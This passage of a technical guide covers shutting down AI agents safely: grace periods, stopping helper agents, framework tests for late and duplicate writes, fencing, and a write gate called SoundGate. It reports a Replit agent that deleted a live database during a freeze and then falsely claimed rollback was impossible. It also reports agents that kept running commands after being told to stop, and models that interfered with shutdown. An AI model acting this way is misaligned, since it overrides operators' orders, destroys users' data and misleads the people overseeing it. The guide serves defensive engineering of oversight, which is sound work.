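A team could measure how long its agent's writes take and choose a waiting period long enough for 99% of them to finish. This method underestimates the risk of cutting off a write, because a stop is more likely to arrive during a long write than a short one.

Suppose a team logs 1,000 writes, made one at a time. Of these, 990 took 1 second each and 10 took 60 seconds each, so 99% finished within a second. The 10 long writes took 600 of the 1,590 seconds spent writing. If a stop arrives at a random moment during a write, there is a 38% chance (600 / 1,590) that the write is one of the long ones.

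Catching a long write is harmless if enough time remains to finish it. If the harness can wait 30 seconds, the stop runs out of time only when it arrives in the first 30 seconds of a long write. The log contains 10 × 30 = 300 such seconds, and 300 / 1,590 is 19%. In general, if the measured writes took d₁, d₂ and so on, and the harness can wait g seconds, the share of mid-write stops that run out of time is

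sum of max(0, dᵢ − g) / sum of dᵢ

The harness also needs time for the other steps. If a preStop hook, saving, releasing locks and reporting together take 10 seconds, the results are:

| Grace period | Time left for the write | Mid-write stops that run out of time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 25% |
| 40 seconds | 30 seconds | 19% |
| 55 seconds | 45 seconds | 9% |
| 70 seconds | 60 seconds | 0% |

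With Kubernetes' default grace period of 30 seconds, a quarter of the stops that arrive during a write would cut the write off, even though 99% of this agent's writes take only a second.

The last row covers only the writes in the log, and a later write could take longer. The team can make 60 seconds a hard limit by having the database abort any write that exceeds it. It can't do this for another company's service, so it needs a margin there and must accept that some outcomes will remain uncertain. A grace period of 90 seconds would be reasonable for this agent. NVIDIA recommends more generous margins for Dynamo, with 30 seconds for requests that take less than 10 seconds and at least 120 seconds for those that take more than 30. Those requests are for generated text, but the need for a margin is the same.

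How long a controlled stop takes depends on the safe point. A stop before the next tool call waits for one write. A stop after the current turn may have to wait for a reply that requests five writes in a row. At 60 seconds per write, that could take 300 seconds plus the time for the reply itself. If the writes run in parallel, the harness waits only for the slowest.

A longer grace period also gives a misbehaving agent more time to write, so shortening the longest writes is better than extending the grace period. If the team split each 60-second write into pieces of at most 5 seconds, and the agent could safely stop after any piece, a 20-second grace period would be enough.

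### Stopping several agents

Many agents hand parts of a task to helper agents, each with its own model loop and tool calls. A stop that reaches only the parent agent can leave the helpers writing to shared state.

In Eino, a cancellation affects only the root agent unless the programmer adds an option called WithRecursive. CloudWeGo's advice on the option is "When in doubt, don't add it." That advice seems wrong for helper agents that write to shared state. Such a helper runs inside one of the parent's tool calls, so a parent that waits for its tool calls to finish may have to wait for the helper's entire task. Eino's commands for stopping the whole loop, however, pass an immediate or safe-point stop on to nested agents. Google's kit passes the stop signal to helper agents and tools without a separate option.

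Killing the helpers first is no better. When a tool fails, the Strands toolkit returns the error to the model so that it can recover or try something else. A parent whose helper has been killed may therefore start another or do the remaining work itself.

The cancellation guides for Eino, Strands and Google's kit don't give an order for stopping a group of agents, but one follows from the steps above:

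1. The parent refuses new work, so that it can't start or replace any helpers.
2. The helpers refuse new work, reach their safe points, report to the parent and exit.
3. The parent combines their reports with its own, saves the result and exits.

The command to refuse new work travels from the parent down, and the agents exit from the bottom up, so the parent needs a later deadline than its helpers. If each helper needs 70 seconds, the parent might have 80, and the supervisor might kill anything still running after 90. If they all had the same deadline, a slow helper could use up the time the parent needs for its report.

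Agents that work side by side also need to stop in a set order if one depends on another's output. Suppose one agent reads customer complaints and queues refund requests, and a second agent pays them. If the second stops first, the queue keeps filling. The first agent should therefore stop before the second, which can then work through the remaining requests or save them for later. If the refunds are wrong, the paying agent has to stop at once, and the unpaid requests can wait in the queue until someone has checked them.

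## Do stop commands really stop the writes?

Stop commands often don't stop the writes. Agent software can tell the operator that a run has stopped while one of its tools is still working. If the tool then changes the shared data, that change is a late write. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks for late writes and three related failures, and none passed every test.

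A late write can do more harm than a write during a grace period, because people act on the report that the agent has stopped. Suppose an operator cancels the migration agent during batch seven, counts 600 rows in the new table and starts a replacement. If the first agent's batch then commits, 100 customers could end up in the table twice. Checking before retrying doesn't fully protect against this. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which tests agents for duplicate writes, a scripted agent that always checked first avoided duplicates except when the original write committed late.

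### What a stop should guarantee

Khan divides a real stop into four guarantees:

- **B1, approval:** While a run waits for a person's decision, no write that needs approval takes effect.
- **B2, rejection:** A write that the person rejects never takes effect.
- **B3, resumption:** Each intended write takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** Once the caller has learned that the run stopped, no further write from that run takes effect.

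B4 covers ordinary stops. The others are included because an approval pause is a temporary stop and people often resume a run after stopping it.

Khan judges all four at the commit point. A tool may therefore keep computing after a stop without violating B4, as long as it doesn't write. B4 also sets no limit on how long a stop may take. A framework could satisfy B4 by waiting an hour for a tool to finish before reporting that the run had stopped.

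Khan infers these guarantees from the names of the commands and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". No framework's developers formally promise them. Khan argues that operators will expect more than the software delivers, and that the frameworks' developers should decide whether a given gap is a bug or a deliberate design.

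### The test programs

Five of the frameworks are for Python: LangGraph (from LangChain), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The sixth, LangGraph.js, is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Khan chose them because they run parallel work in different ways.

For each failure, Khan wrote the smallest program that could show it. Ordinary functions, rather than a language model, carry out the agent's steps, so the program does the same thing every time. The tool adds one line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation. For a cancellation, it was a log line that appeared after the caller had learned of the cancellation. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

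Tests like these show that a failure can happen and how, but not how often it happens in practice. The study is also a single-author preprint. Khan proposes a fix, a separate program that approves each write, and so has some interest in finding failures. However, Khan provides the test programs and their logs for others to check, and several of the results follow from well-known properties of Python and JavaScript.

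### Writes after a cancellation

In the Python frameworks, a late write happens like this:

1. The framework starts a slow tool on a worker thread, so that the rest of the program can carry on.
2. The operator cancels the run.
3. The framework stops waiting for the tool and reports that the run is cancelled.
4. The thread keeps running, because Python can't end a thread from outside.
5. The tool reaches its commit point and writes.

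All five Python frameworks failed this test. Three of them passed when Khan wrote the same tool as a coroutine, a function that hands control back to the program whenever it has to wait for something. Python can raise an error inside the coroutine while it waits, ending it before it writes. JavaScript can't do this because its asynchronous work runs in objects called promises, which no other code can interrupt. LangGraph.js therefore acknowledged the cancellation, but the write still happened.

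Whether a Python agent stops cleanly can therefore depend on whether a programmer defined the tool with "async def" or "def". An operator can't tell which was used from the stop button.

The tools in these tests wrote to a log inside the same program, so even the clean results don't cover a request that a coroutine has already sent to another company's server.

Khan considers late writes less serious than writes during an approval pause, because a stop leaves at most one write in flight. This seems to understate the risk from agents that change data in bulk. A single tool call can delete 50,000 rows, and one reply from the model can start several calls.

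Later releases still seem to have the problem. According to *Airlock* (2026), a tool call may already have started when someone cancels a run in LangGraph 1.2.16, and CrewAI 1.15.28 has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and iterations.

### Writes after a timeout

A timeout is a stop that the software triggers by itself. The framework starts a tool, waits for a set time and then reports that the tool timed out. If the tool runs on a thread, the timeout ends only the wait, and the thread can still finish its work and write a minute later.

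Khan found writes after a timeout in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout setting for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, as a developer would have to.

The other three frameworks behaved differently from one another:

- The OpenAI Agents SDK refuses to attach a timeout to a tool that it can't cancel. The developer gets an error when setting up the tool, long before any agent runs.
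- CrewAI reports the timeout only after the tool has finished and written. The write isn't late by Khan's definition, but a caller who set a limit of 10 seconds might wait a minute and find that the write went through anyway.
- LlamaIndex passed.

OpenAI's solution is the best of these for shared data because it forces the developer to deal with the problem before an operator has to rely on the timeout.

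### Writes during an approval pause

Many companies let an agent work alone but require a person to approve risky actions. Suppose an agent has to delete a customer's account and email the customer to confirm it, and the company requires approval for deletions:

1. The model requests the deletion and the email in one reply.
2. The framework starts both tool calls side by side.
3. The deletion waits for approval. The email tool has no approval step of its own, so it sends the email.
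4. The reviewer rejects the deletion, but the customer has already read that the account is gone.

All five frameworks that can request approval before a tool runs allowed the parallel write to run. CrewAI collects human feedback only after the tool has run, so Khan left it out of this test. A quicker reviewer would not help, because in the failing runs the parallel write finished before the framework returned control to any program that could have delivered the reviewer's decision.

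To find out which writes get through, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. LangGraph works in rounds: it runs every step that is ready, waits for all of them, and then starts the next round. The results depended entirely on where the write stood in relation to the approval step:

| Position of the write | Writes that landed during the pause |
|---|---|
| Same round as the approval step | 577 of 577 |
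| A parallel branch, but a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval step on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

An operator who reads that the run is "paused" will probably assume that nothing is going out. A framework developer could fairly say that the settings allowed the email, since nobody marked it as needing approval. In LangGraph, a developer can avoid the problem by placing every consequential write after the approval step instead of in parallel with it.

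### Writes repeated on resumption

When a LangGraph run resumes after a pause, the interrupted step restarts from the beginning. If that step charges a customer's card and then asks for approval to ship the goods, approving the shipment charges the card a second time. Khan found this in both the Python and JavaScript versions. LangGraph's documentation does mention the restart.

Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LlamaIndex did not repeat the write, because they save completed results or progress and reuse them when the run resumes.

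A crash can have the same effect as a pause. Khan reported a flaw in how LangGraph saves completed work. The program sends a finished step's results and the next checkpoint to storage without controlling which is saved first. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the step and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the repeated write.

Khan reports no result for CrewAI on resumption, but *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested version 1.15.2. In that test, one step finished, the next crashed, and the run resumed from a checkpoint. CrewAI ran the finished step again, although its documentation says it resumes "without re-running completed work".

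The repeated write was also hard to notice. CrewAI had rebuilt its own records from their starting values, so its counter read 11, as if each step had run once. Only a separate log of outside effects contained the second write. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's records looked correct.

### Results by framework

The table gives Khan's results. "Clean" means that no violation occurred.

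| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a thread | Cancelled, coroutine or promise | Timeout | Approval pause | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Late write | Clean | Late write | Parallel write | Repeated write |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Late write | No result | Clean | Parallel write | Clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Late write | Clean | Late write | Parallel write | Clean |
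| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Late write | Clean | Clean for coroutines, refused for other tools | Parallel write | Clean |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Late write | No result | Write lands, then the timeout is reported | No approval before tools run | No result |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Does not apply | Late write | Late write | Parallel write | Repeated write |

Some frameworks avoid late writes after a timeout, and some avoid repeated writes on resumption, so both failures are avoidable. But every Python framework let a tool running on a thread write after it was cancelled, and every framework that can ask for approval before a tool runs let a parallel write through. Khan argues that frameworks face a trade-off in handling the approval pause. They can make parallel writes wait for one another, which is slower, or check each write against the state of the run just before the write takes effect.

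### How often do models trigger the approval failure?

A parallel write can slip through only if the model requests a risky action in the same reply as another action. Khan measured how often this happens by running each model 100 times on each of ten tasks, with one consequential tool and two read-only tools per task. GPT-4o combined the consequential call with a read in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rate varied widely by task: GPT-4o did it in 75 of 100 runs of one clean-up task but never in a transfer task, where Claude did it in 34 of 100 runs.

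Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and used three of the tasks that most often produced the pattern. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a write took effect during the approval pause:

| Model | Runs with a write during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model combined the calls, the write got through. The overall rate of 18% is a poor guide to ordinary use because Khan picked tasks that produce the pattern.

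Khan's workflow design also contributed, because it put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential write on a parallel one. If the pause guarded the consequential tool itself, the harmless read would run during the pause and the write would wait, as all 363 writes placed after the approval step did in the random workflows. The 215 runs therefore show what happens when a live model is used in a workflow with this weakness, but not how common the weakness is in real workflows.

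The pattern almost disappeared on tasks that Khan didn't create. On τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, Khan recorded 431 replies with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude. Of these, 71 contained a write that would need approval, and none combined that write with a read. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time.

In the one exception, which is the more dangerous case, GPT-4o requested two or more writes together in 9 of its 52 replies with such a write, so holding one for approval would not hold the others. Claude never did this. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it requested both in a single reply in all 500 runs.

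An operator can't rely on a model's habit of writing one thing at a time. The habit depends on the task, and models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may not share it.

### Temporal

Developers worried about these failures might use a durable execution engine, which records every completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal (server version 1.31.2), one of the best-known engines. Temporal calls a step that affects the outside world an "activity".

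Temporal prevented repeated writes. Khan shut down the program running the workflow and had a new one continue from the recorded history. The write still happened only once, because Temporal returned the recorded result instead of running the activity again.

On the other tests, Temporal did no better than the agent frameworks. A parallel write went through during the approval pause, and an activity that exceeded its time limit wrote after the caller had received the timeout. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that waiting for approval on one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count the parallel write as a broken promise.

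Whether cancellation stopped the write depended on heartbeats, the short messages that an activity sends to the Temporal server while it works. An activity can receive a cancellation only through these heartbeats. In the test, the activity received the cancellation and wrote nothing when it sent heartbeats, but without them it still wrote after the caller had been notified of the cancellation.

The programmer has to add the heartbeats, and their timing limits how quickly a stop can take effect. An activity that sends one every ten seconds could keep writing for about ten seconds after someone cancels it. Stopping an activity in Temporal therefore depends on the tool's code, much as it does in the agent toolkits where a tool has to check for a stop signal.

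### Reports from users

Khan also searched public issue trackers and found 13 reports of such failures, dated between March 2025 and May 2026. Six concern repeated work on resumption, five concern parallel approvals and two concern cancellation. In one cancellation report, a nested LangGraph workflow didn't stop when its parent was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. The second report is a reason for some caution about LlamaIndex's clean timeout result in the table.

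The five reports on parallel approvals concern how the software handles several pending approvals at once. None describes a write that took effect while someone was deciding, so the evidence for parallel writes comes only from Khan's experiments.

Two reports in more than a year don't show that late writes are rare, because most users who see "cancelled" have no reason to check the database afterwards. If they later find an unexpected change, they may blame the tool. Khan treats the reports only as evidence that these failures also happen outside the laboratory.

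### A harness that failed its own stop test

Joshi's catalogue of harness design decisions includes a card with five clauses, titled "A stop that is true everywhere". A clause is marked "tested" if a test for it existed and passed in Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, and "open" if it is unresolved or turned out to be false there.

| After a stop | Status |
|---|---|
| No tool starts and the harness sends the model no new request | Tested |
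| The harness withdraws every open approval request | Tested |
| Helper agents stop and report who stopped them | Tested |
| The model later receives only true information about what happened | Open |
| The process runs its closing routines and exits with the right code | Open |

None of these clauses requires a running write to stop. Joshi lets the builder choose whether to kill the tool's processes and lose the partial work, or let background work continue and tell the model about it. Joshi's card is less strict than Khan's B4 about writes but stricter about what the harness reports.

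Crewroom failed the item. Joshi sent the harness a Ctrl-C four seconds into a tool's 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running until it finished. The harness waited for it and then exited with code 0, which normally means success. The same thing happened in all three runs. In a similar test, the harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command went on to finish.

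Killing Crewroom outright worked better than the gentler stop, which had neither ended the write nor led to a truthful report. In three other runs, Joshi killed the harness four seconds into a 30-second command, which also stopped the command. When the session resumed, the harness sent the model a notice that the outcome was unknown and needed checking.

That result won't hold for every harness, since killing a harness often leaves its tools running. Even in Crewroom, 15 of 88 runs had processes started by tools that were still running one second after the harness exited.

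Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and did the scoring. This would seriously weaken a passing result, but a developer has little reason to invent a failure in their own product. We don't know how common the failure is in other harnesses.

People also use the stop button quite often. Logs from about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom show 40 turns that the person stopped and 320 that finished normally.

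### Pressing Stop in every phase

A stop can work perfectly while the model is writing and fail while a tool is running. Joshi's test therefore uses a scripted stand-in for the model, which can hold the harness in any phase for as long as needed. The tester presses Stop in each of six phases:

- before the harness sends a request to the model
- while the model's reply is arriving
- while an approval request is open
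- while a hook is running (a hook is a program that the user has set to run at fixed points)
- while a tool is running
- while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request

After each stop, the tester checks that no new tool or request has started, that no process is left over, that the model has received an accurate explanation, and that the exit code is right.

Some of the errors Joshi lists are easy to miss. A person might click "Allow" on an approval request that is still on the screen after a stop, and the harness might then run the action. The harness might also tell the model that someone refused an action when the request closed only because of the stop.

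Timing errors may appear only occasionally, so Joshi repeats the approval and hook phases 30 times. Thirty clean runs are still weak evidence. A stop that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of passing all 30 (0.9³⁰). A team needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a stop that fails one time in a hundred.

The effect of a stop also depends on how it reaches the harness. Joshi's scripted tests covered exit codes and the messages to the model, but Crewroom got both wrong when it received a real Ctrl-C in its one-shot mode, where it handles a single prompt and exits. A team should test every way its operators can stop the agent.

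### Four measurements for a stop test

Khan's and Joshi's tests together suggest four things to measure. The last column applies them to Crewroom's Ctrl-C test, assuming the command wrote at the end of its 30 seconds.

| Measurement | Definition | Target | Crewroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to last write | Time from the stop command to the run's last commit | Within the grace period | About 26 seconds |
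| Late writes | Commits after the software reported the stop | 0 | 1 |
| Live child processes | Processes started by tools and still running after the report | 0 | At least 1 |
| Truth of the final report | Whether each statement in the report matches the data | No false statements | False |

The first two measurements capture different things. If a harness waits 20 seconds for a tool and then truthfully reports the stop, it has no late writes, but its time to last write is 20 seconds. A harness that reports the stop immediately may look faster but be less safe.

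The team should take these measurements at the store, because the harness's own records may be wrong, as CrewAI's were after the repeated write. A test store can add a line to a log whenever a write commits, and the tester can add a marker line to the same log when the software reports the stop. Any line from the stopped run that appears after the marker is a late write. The order of the lines is more reliable than their timestamps, since two events can fall in the same millisecond.

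The tester must also keep watching for longer than the slowest write can take. If the database aborts any write after 60 seconds, a 10-second check can miss a write that finishes later.

The tests should include every kind of tool the agent uses. For a Python agent, that might mean a coroutine, a tool on a worker thread, a command run as a separate process, and a request to a slow outside service. At least one test should have several of these writing at once.

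The team can check the final report with a method from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, which grades agents by the log of committed writes and the final state of the data. It counts an "overclaim" when an agent reports a task as complete although the task failed or a duplicate write remains. In a stop test, an overclaim would be a write that the log shows as committed but the report lists as undone or omits.

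A harness could avoid every overclaim by listing all its writes as uncertain, but someone would then have to check each one by hand. The team should therefore also count the writes that the report lists as uncertain even though the harness had received confirmation.

Finally, the tester should resume the stopped run, let it finish and look in the log for writes that appear twice.

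## Where must a stop be enforced?

A stop can act on the model, the harness, the process they run in, the agent's credentials or network connection, or the store that receives the writes. Only a stop enforced at the store, or at a gate that every write has to pass through, can guarantee that nothing from the stopped run takes effect later. Stops that act closer to the model leave more of the agent working, which makes an orderly clean-up easier.

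| Where the stop acts | What ends at once | What can continue | Is clean-up still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Nothing for certain | Everything | Yes, by the agent, if the model complies |
| Model's endpoint | New replies from the model | Tool calls the model has already requested | Yes, by the harness, without the model |
| Harness | New tool calls | Running tools and requests already sent | Yes, a controlled stop normally runs here |
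| Process or container | The harness and any tools inside it | Requests that a server has already received | Only by another program or a person |
| Credentials | New logins | Sessions already open, and access tokens until they expire | Not under the agent's identity |
| Network | New requests, and replies to earlier ones | Requests that a server has already received, and changes to local files | Only of local files |
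| Receiving store | New writes from the stopped run | The agent's computing, and its writes to other stores | Yes, under a new run number or another identity |

### Instructions to the model

An instruction is the weakest of these stops because it works only if the model follows it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of an online community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any change to live systems, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

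The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every earlier version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July saying that the rollback worked after all. Accounts differ on how he restored the data. Fortune writes that he recovered it manually, while a Replit executive told IT Brew that the company had snapshots and that the user could go back to one with a click. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, also stated that a rollback covers database changes.

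On 20 July Lemkin tried to freeze changes again, and by his account the agent broke the freeze within seconds.

The public account comes mostly from Lemkin's posts, which include the agent's own explanation that it had panicked. That explanation is no better evidence than the false statement about the rollback, since a model generated both. But Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted live data, so the agent must have had write access to it during the freeze. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. If the agent has no access to the live database, it can't delete it, whatever commands the model generates.

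In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often agents stop when told to. Each agent had to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, it received a notice to issue no more commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

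| Model | Where the notice appeared | Mentioned the notice | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeat test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeat test | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the original test, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the stop notice, roughly the rest of the task. When the notice was in the conversation, they tended to finish the check and then mention that someone had asked them to stop.

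It is partly sensible for agents to ignore a notice in command output. Attackers hide instructions in text that agents read, and an agent that stopped for any such text would be easy to sabotage. But this doesn't explain why the agents kept working when notices appeared in the conversation, since they mentioned every one.

The same models were much better at not starting a task than at stopping in the middle of one. When a server's login notice barred automated access, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15. Gemini, which stopped most often in mid-task, withdrew in only 11. An operator therefore can't infer from a model's compliance in one situation that it will comply in the other.

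These models are old, and the newest of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025. Munirathinam also ran a simulated task with six models, including the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. On their own, the six stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and none of the other five stopped in more than 5 of 20. Developers have released newer models since, and models differ so much that an operator would have to test the one in use. In other research, some models have interfered with a shutdown to finish their task.

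An instruction to the model can still help in a controlled stop, because the model's context may hold the only record of the remaining work. The harness can prompt the model for a final report while blocking further writes.

### The model's endpoint, the harness and the process

The model's endpoint is the server address the harness sends its requests to. Blocking it helps when an operator can't reach the machine that runs the harness. But if the model's last reply requested five deletions, the harness can still carry out all five. If its programmer set up a backup model, the harness may also treat the block as an outage and switch to that model.

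A stop in the harness doesn't depend on the model's compliance. Munirathinam added a program to the harness that searches every tool result for the halt notice and, if it finds one, ends the loop before the model can reply. The program stopped all 120 runs in the six-model test and never triggered in 60 runs without a notice. It always ends the loop when it finds the notice, so these results only show that the code works. The tools were also simulated, so the test doesn't cover the late writes that Khan found in real frameworks.

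Killing the process or container works even if the harness has hung. But systems such as Kubernetes normally restart a container that dies, so the operator must also prevent the restart. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, a commercial product from 2026, ends an agent, blocks it from restarting and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. An executive at another security company told Cybernews that the harder problem is working out in time which agent to stop.

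### Credentials and network access

Suppose the migration agent has charged the shop 500 euros twice and is about to charge it again. An operator revokes the agent's key for the billing service. This prevents a third charge, but it also stops the agent's harness from refunding the second, because a refund needs a valid key.

Revoking access therefore blocks compensation as well as further harmful writes. It also blocks any rollback that needs a command from the agent's side, such as cancelling a pending two-phase transaction or reverting a change in the shared repository. An ordinary open transaction is an exception, because the database rolls it back automatically when the connection ends.

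Revocation may also take effect later than the operator expects. PostgreSQL checks a password when a session opens, so changing the password leaves an open session running until an administrator ends it. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even if someone has revoked it. If the token lasts an hour, the agent may be able to keep writing for up to an hour after the revocation.

Cutting the network blocks confirmations as well as requests. If the billing service has just made a charge, its reply can't reach the harness, which then has no way to tell whether the charge went through. The database may also take hours to detect that the connection is dead, and an open transaction keeps its locks until then.

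The remedy is a separate clean-up identity. This is an account, created before anything goes wrong, that the agent can't use and that stays valid when the operator revokes the agent's access. For the migration, it might have these permissions:

- In the database, it can read the tables, end the agent's sessions and roll back its pending transactions.
- In the repository, it can revert the agent's changes.
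- At the billing service, it can list and refund charges but not make new ones.

The operator first revokes the agent's access and ends its open sessions. A person or a tested script then uses the clean-up identity to find out which writes took effect and undo them where necessary. The clean-up has to run on a different machine with its own network connection, or cutting off the agent will stop the clean-up too.

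A team should test these permissions in advance, because some systems restrict who can undo what. In PostgreSQL, for instance, only the user who prepared a two-phase transaction or an administrator with full rights can roll it back. The clean-up identity is also a risk, because anyone who steals it could issue refunds. The team can limit refund amounts, log every use of the identity, and keep its password off the agent's machine.

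Each agent should also have its own identity. If ten agents share one key, revoking it to stop one cuts off the other nine, perhaps in the middle of their own writes.

### Fencing

All of these stops can miss a write that is already on its way. Fencing catches it on arrival. Every write includes the number of the run that sent it, and the store refuses any number that is too low:

1. The supervisor starts run 7 of the migration agent, and each of its writes carries the number 7.
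2. Run 7 sends the records of batch seven, but the network delays the request.
3. An operator stops run 7, and the supervisor sets the store's minimum run number to 8.
4. Run 8 starts, finds 600 rows in the new table and copies batch seven itself.
5. The delayed request from run 7 arrives. The store refuses it because 7 is below 8.

Without the fence, the table could contain batch seven twice.

The idea comes from work on locks shared between computers. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lock with a time limit and receives the number 33. The program freezes, and the lock expires before it wakes. Meanwhile, a second program takes the lock, receives the number 34 and writes. When the first program wakes and sends its write with the number 33, the store rejects it because it has already processed a write with a higher number.

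This version is not enough to stop an agent, because the store would keep accepting writes from run 7 until run 8 made its first write, and there may never be a run 8. The supervisor therefore has to raise the minimum itself at the moment of the stop, as in step 3.

The store has to check whether the agent's run is still allowed to continue, since it is the last to handle the write. Kleppmann explains that a check by the agent's tool just before each write fails because the computer can pause the program between the check and the write. The network can also delay a request after the program has sent it, and in one incident at GitHub, the delay was about 90 seconds. etcd, an open-source store that programs use to coordinate their work, comes with two demonstration programs that reproduce the expired-lock problem and the solution of having the store make the check.

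In a database, the check can be part of the transaction that makes the change:

```
for each write from run r:
    begin a transaction
    read the minimum run number and lock it against changes
    if r is below the minimum: abort
    make the change
    commit
```

The lock prevents the supervisor from raising the minimum while a transaction that has passed the check is still open. Once the supervisor's update succeeds, every write from run 7 either has committed or will fail. The harness or supervisor should report the run as stopped only after the update succeeds. If a transaction from run 7 hangs and blocks the update, an administrator can end its database session.

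The database should run this check itself, for example in a stored procedure that is the agent's only way to change the table. If the check is in the agent's own code, a tool that leaves it out can still write.

Fencing can't undo a write that has already committed. If batch seven committed a second before the stop, its 100 records stay in the table until someone removes them.

A fence can also cause a partial write, because it blocks all of the run's later writes, including the second half of a change. In the warehouse transfer, for example, a fence raised between the two updates leaves 20 chairs missing from the records. A new run or the clean-up identity then has to correct them.

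### SoundGate

Fencing works only if the store compares the numbers, and a typical billing service or email provider doesn't. A company can instead put a gate in front of such services. Khan built SoundGate, one such gate, in response to the failures found in the agent frameworks. It runs as a separate program, so a framework's faulty stop command can't switch it off.

Before a tool writes, it submits a request to SoundGate with the run's identifier, an idempotency key for the write, and a marker for whether the write needs approval. The tool may write only if SoundGate answers "release". SoundGate applies its rule in this order:

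1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the write.
2. If SoundGate has already released a write with this run and key, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected this write, refuse it.
4. If the write needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, record the write as released and let the tool proceed.

The order gives cancellation priority over approval. If a reviewer approves a held write after someone has cancelled its run, SoundGate still refuses it.

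These steps are meant to provide four properties, one for each guarantee from B1 to B4. Step 4 covers approval (B1), step 3 rejection (B2) and step 2 resumption (B3). Step 1 covers cancellation (B4) by fencing off every later submission from the run. SoundGate also drops any writes it was holding for that run.

The protection against duplicates depends on the key. If a framework creates a new key when it repeats a step, SoundGate treats the repeated write as a new one. Khan therefore recommends building the key from the action itself, for example from "refund" plus the order number.

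The fence has a gap, as follows from Kleppmann's argument. SoundGate checks the write before the tool sends it, and the tool may pause in between. If an operator cancels the run during that pause, the write can still go out because SoundGate has already released it. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't take back a released write that is in flight at an outside service. To satisfy B4 in full, the harness would have to wait for the outcome of every released write before reporting the stop.

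Cancelling a run also blocks its clean-up. If SoundGate has released a payment authorisation but blocks the later step that collects the money, the authorisation stays in place. Any program that cancels the authorisation through the gate needs its own run identifier.

### Formal checks of the gate

Khan checked SoundGate's rule in four ways:

| Tool | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the rule, handling one request at a time | All 11 items proved |
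| TLC | Every possible order of events for up to four runs with three keys each | About 75 million states, no violation |
| TLAPS | The same model with any number of runs and keys | All 68 proof steps succeeded |
| Loom | The actual program, with two threads competing | No failure in 3 scenarios |

The first three results concern a mathematical model of SoundGate, and the program could differ from the model. To look for differences, Khan ran about 12 million random operations through both and found none. The paper makes clear that this testing, though extensive, doesn't prove that the program is correct. The proofs also don't cover the operating system or the network connection.

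The work found bugs. In an early version of SoundGate, a tool could get a held write released by resubmitting it without the approval marker. A reviewer's later approval would then release the write a second time.

### Effectiveness and cost

Khan repeated the framework tests with every write going through SoundGate, which blocked all the violations in the six frameworks. With the gate, no agent wrote during the approval pause in any of the 1,200 live-model runs.

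A gate that refused everything would also pass those tests, so Khan tested whether SoundGate lets legitimate work through. In 20 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the agent submitted 20 writes, each with immediate approval, and SoundGate released them all. The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write, while a typical task took more than half a minute. Twenty writes are too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals.

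In a separate speed test, one request took about 0.05 milliseconds when SoundGate kept its records only in memory. A crash would erase those records, including which runs someone had cancelled. SoundGate can save each decision to disk before answering, which raises the typical time to 7 to 11 milliseconds. That is still short compared with the 200 milliseconds a payment request might take.

If SoundGate is down, tools must not write, because letting them proceed would remove the protection. An outage therefore stops writes from every agent that depends on SoundGate.

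### Every write must pass through the gate

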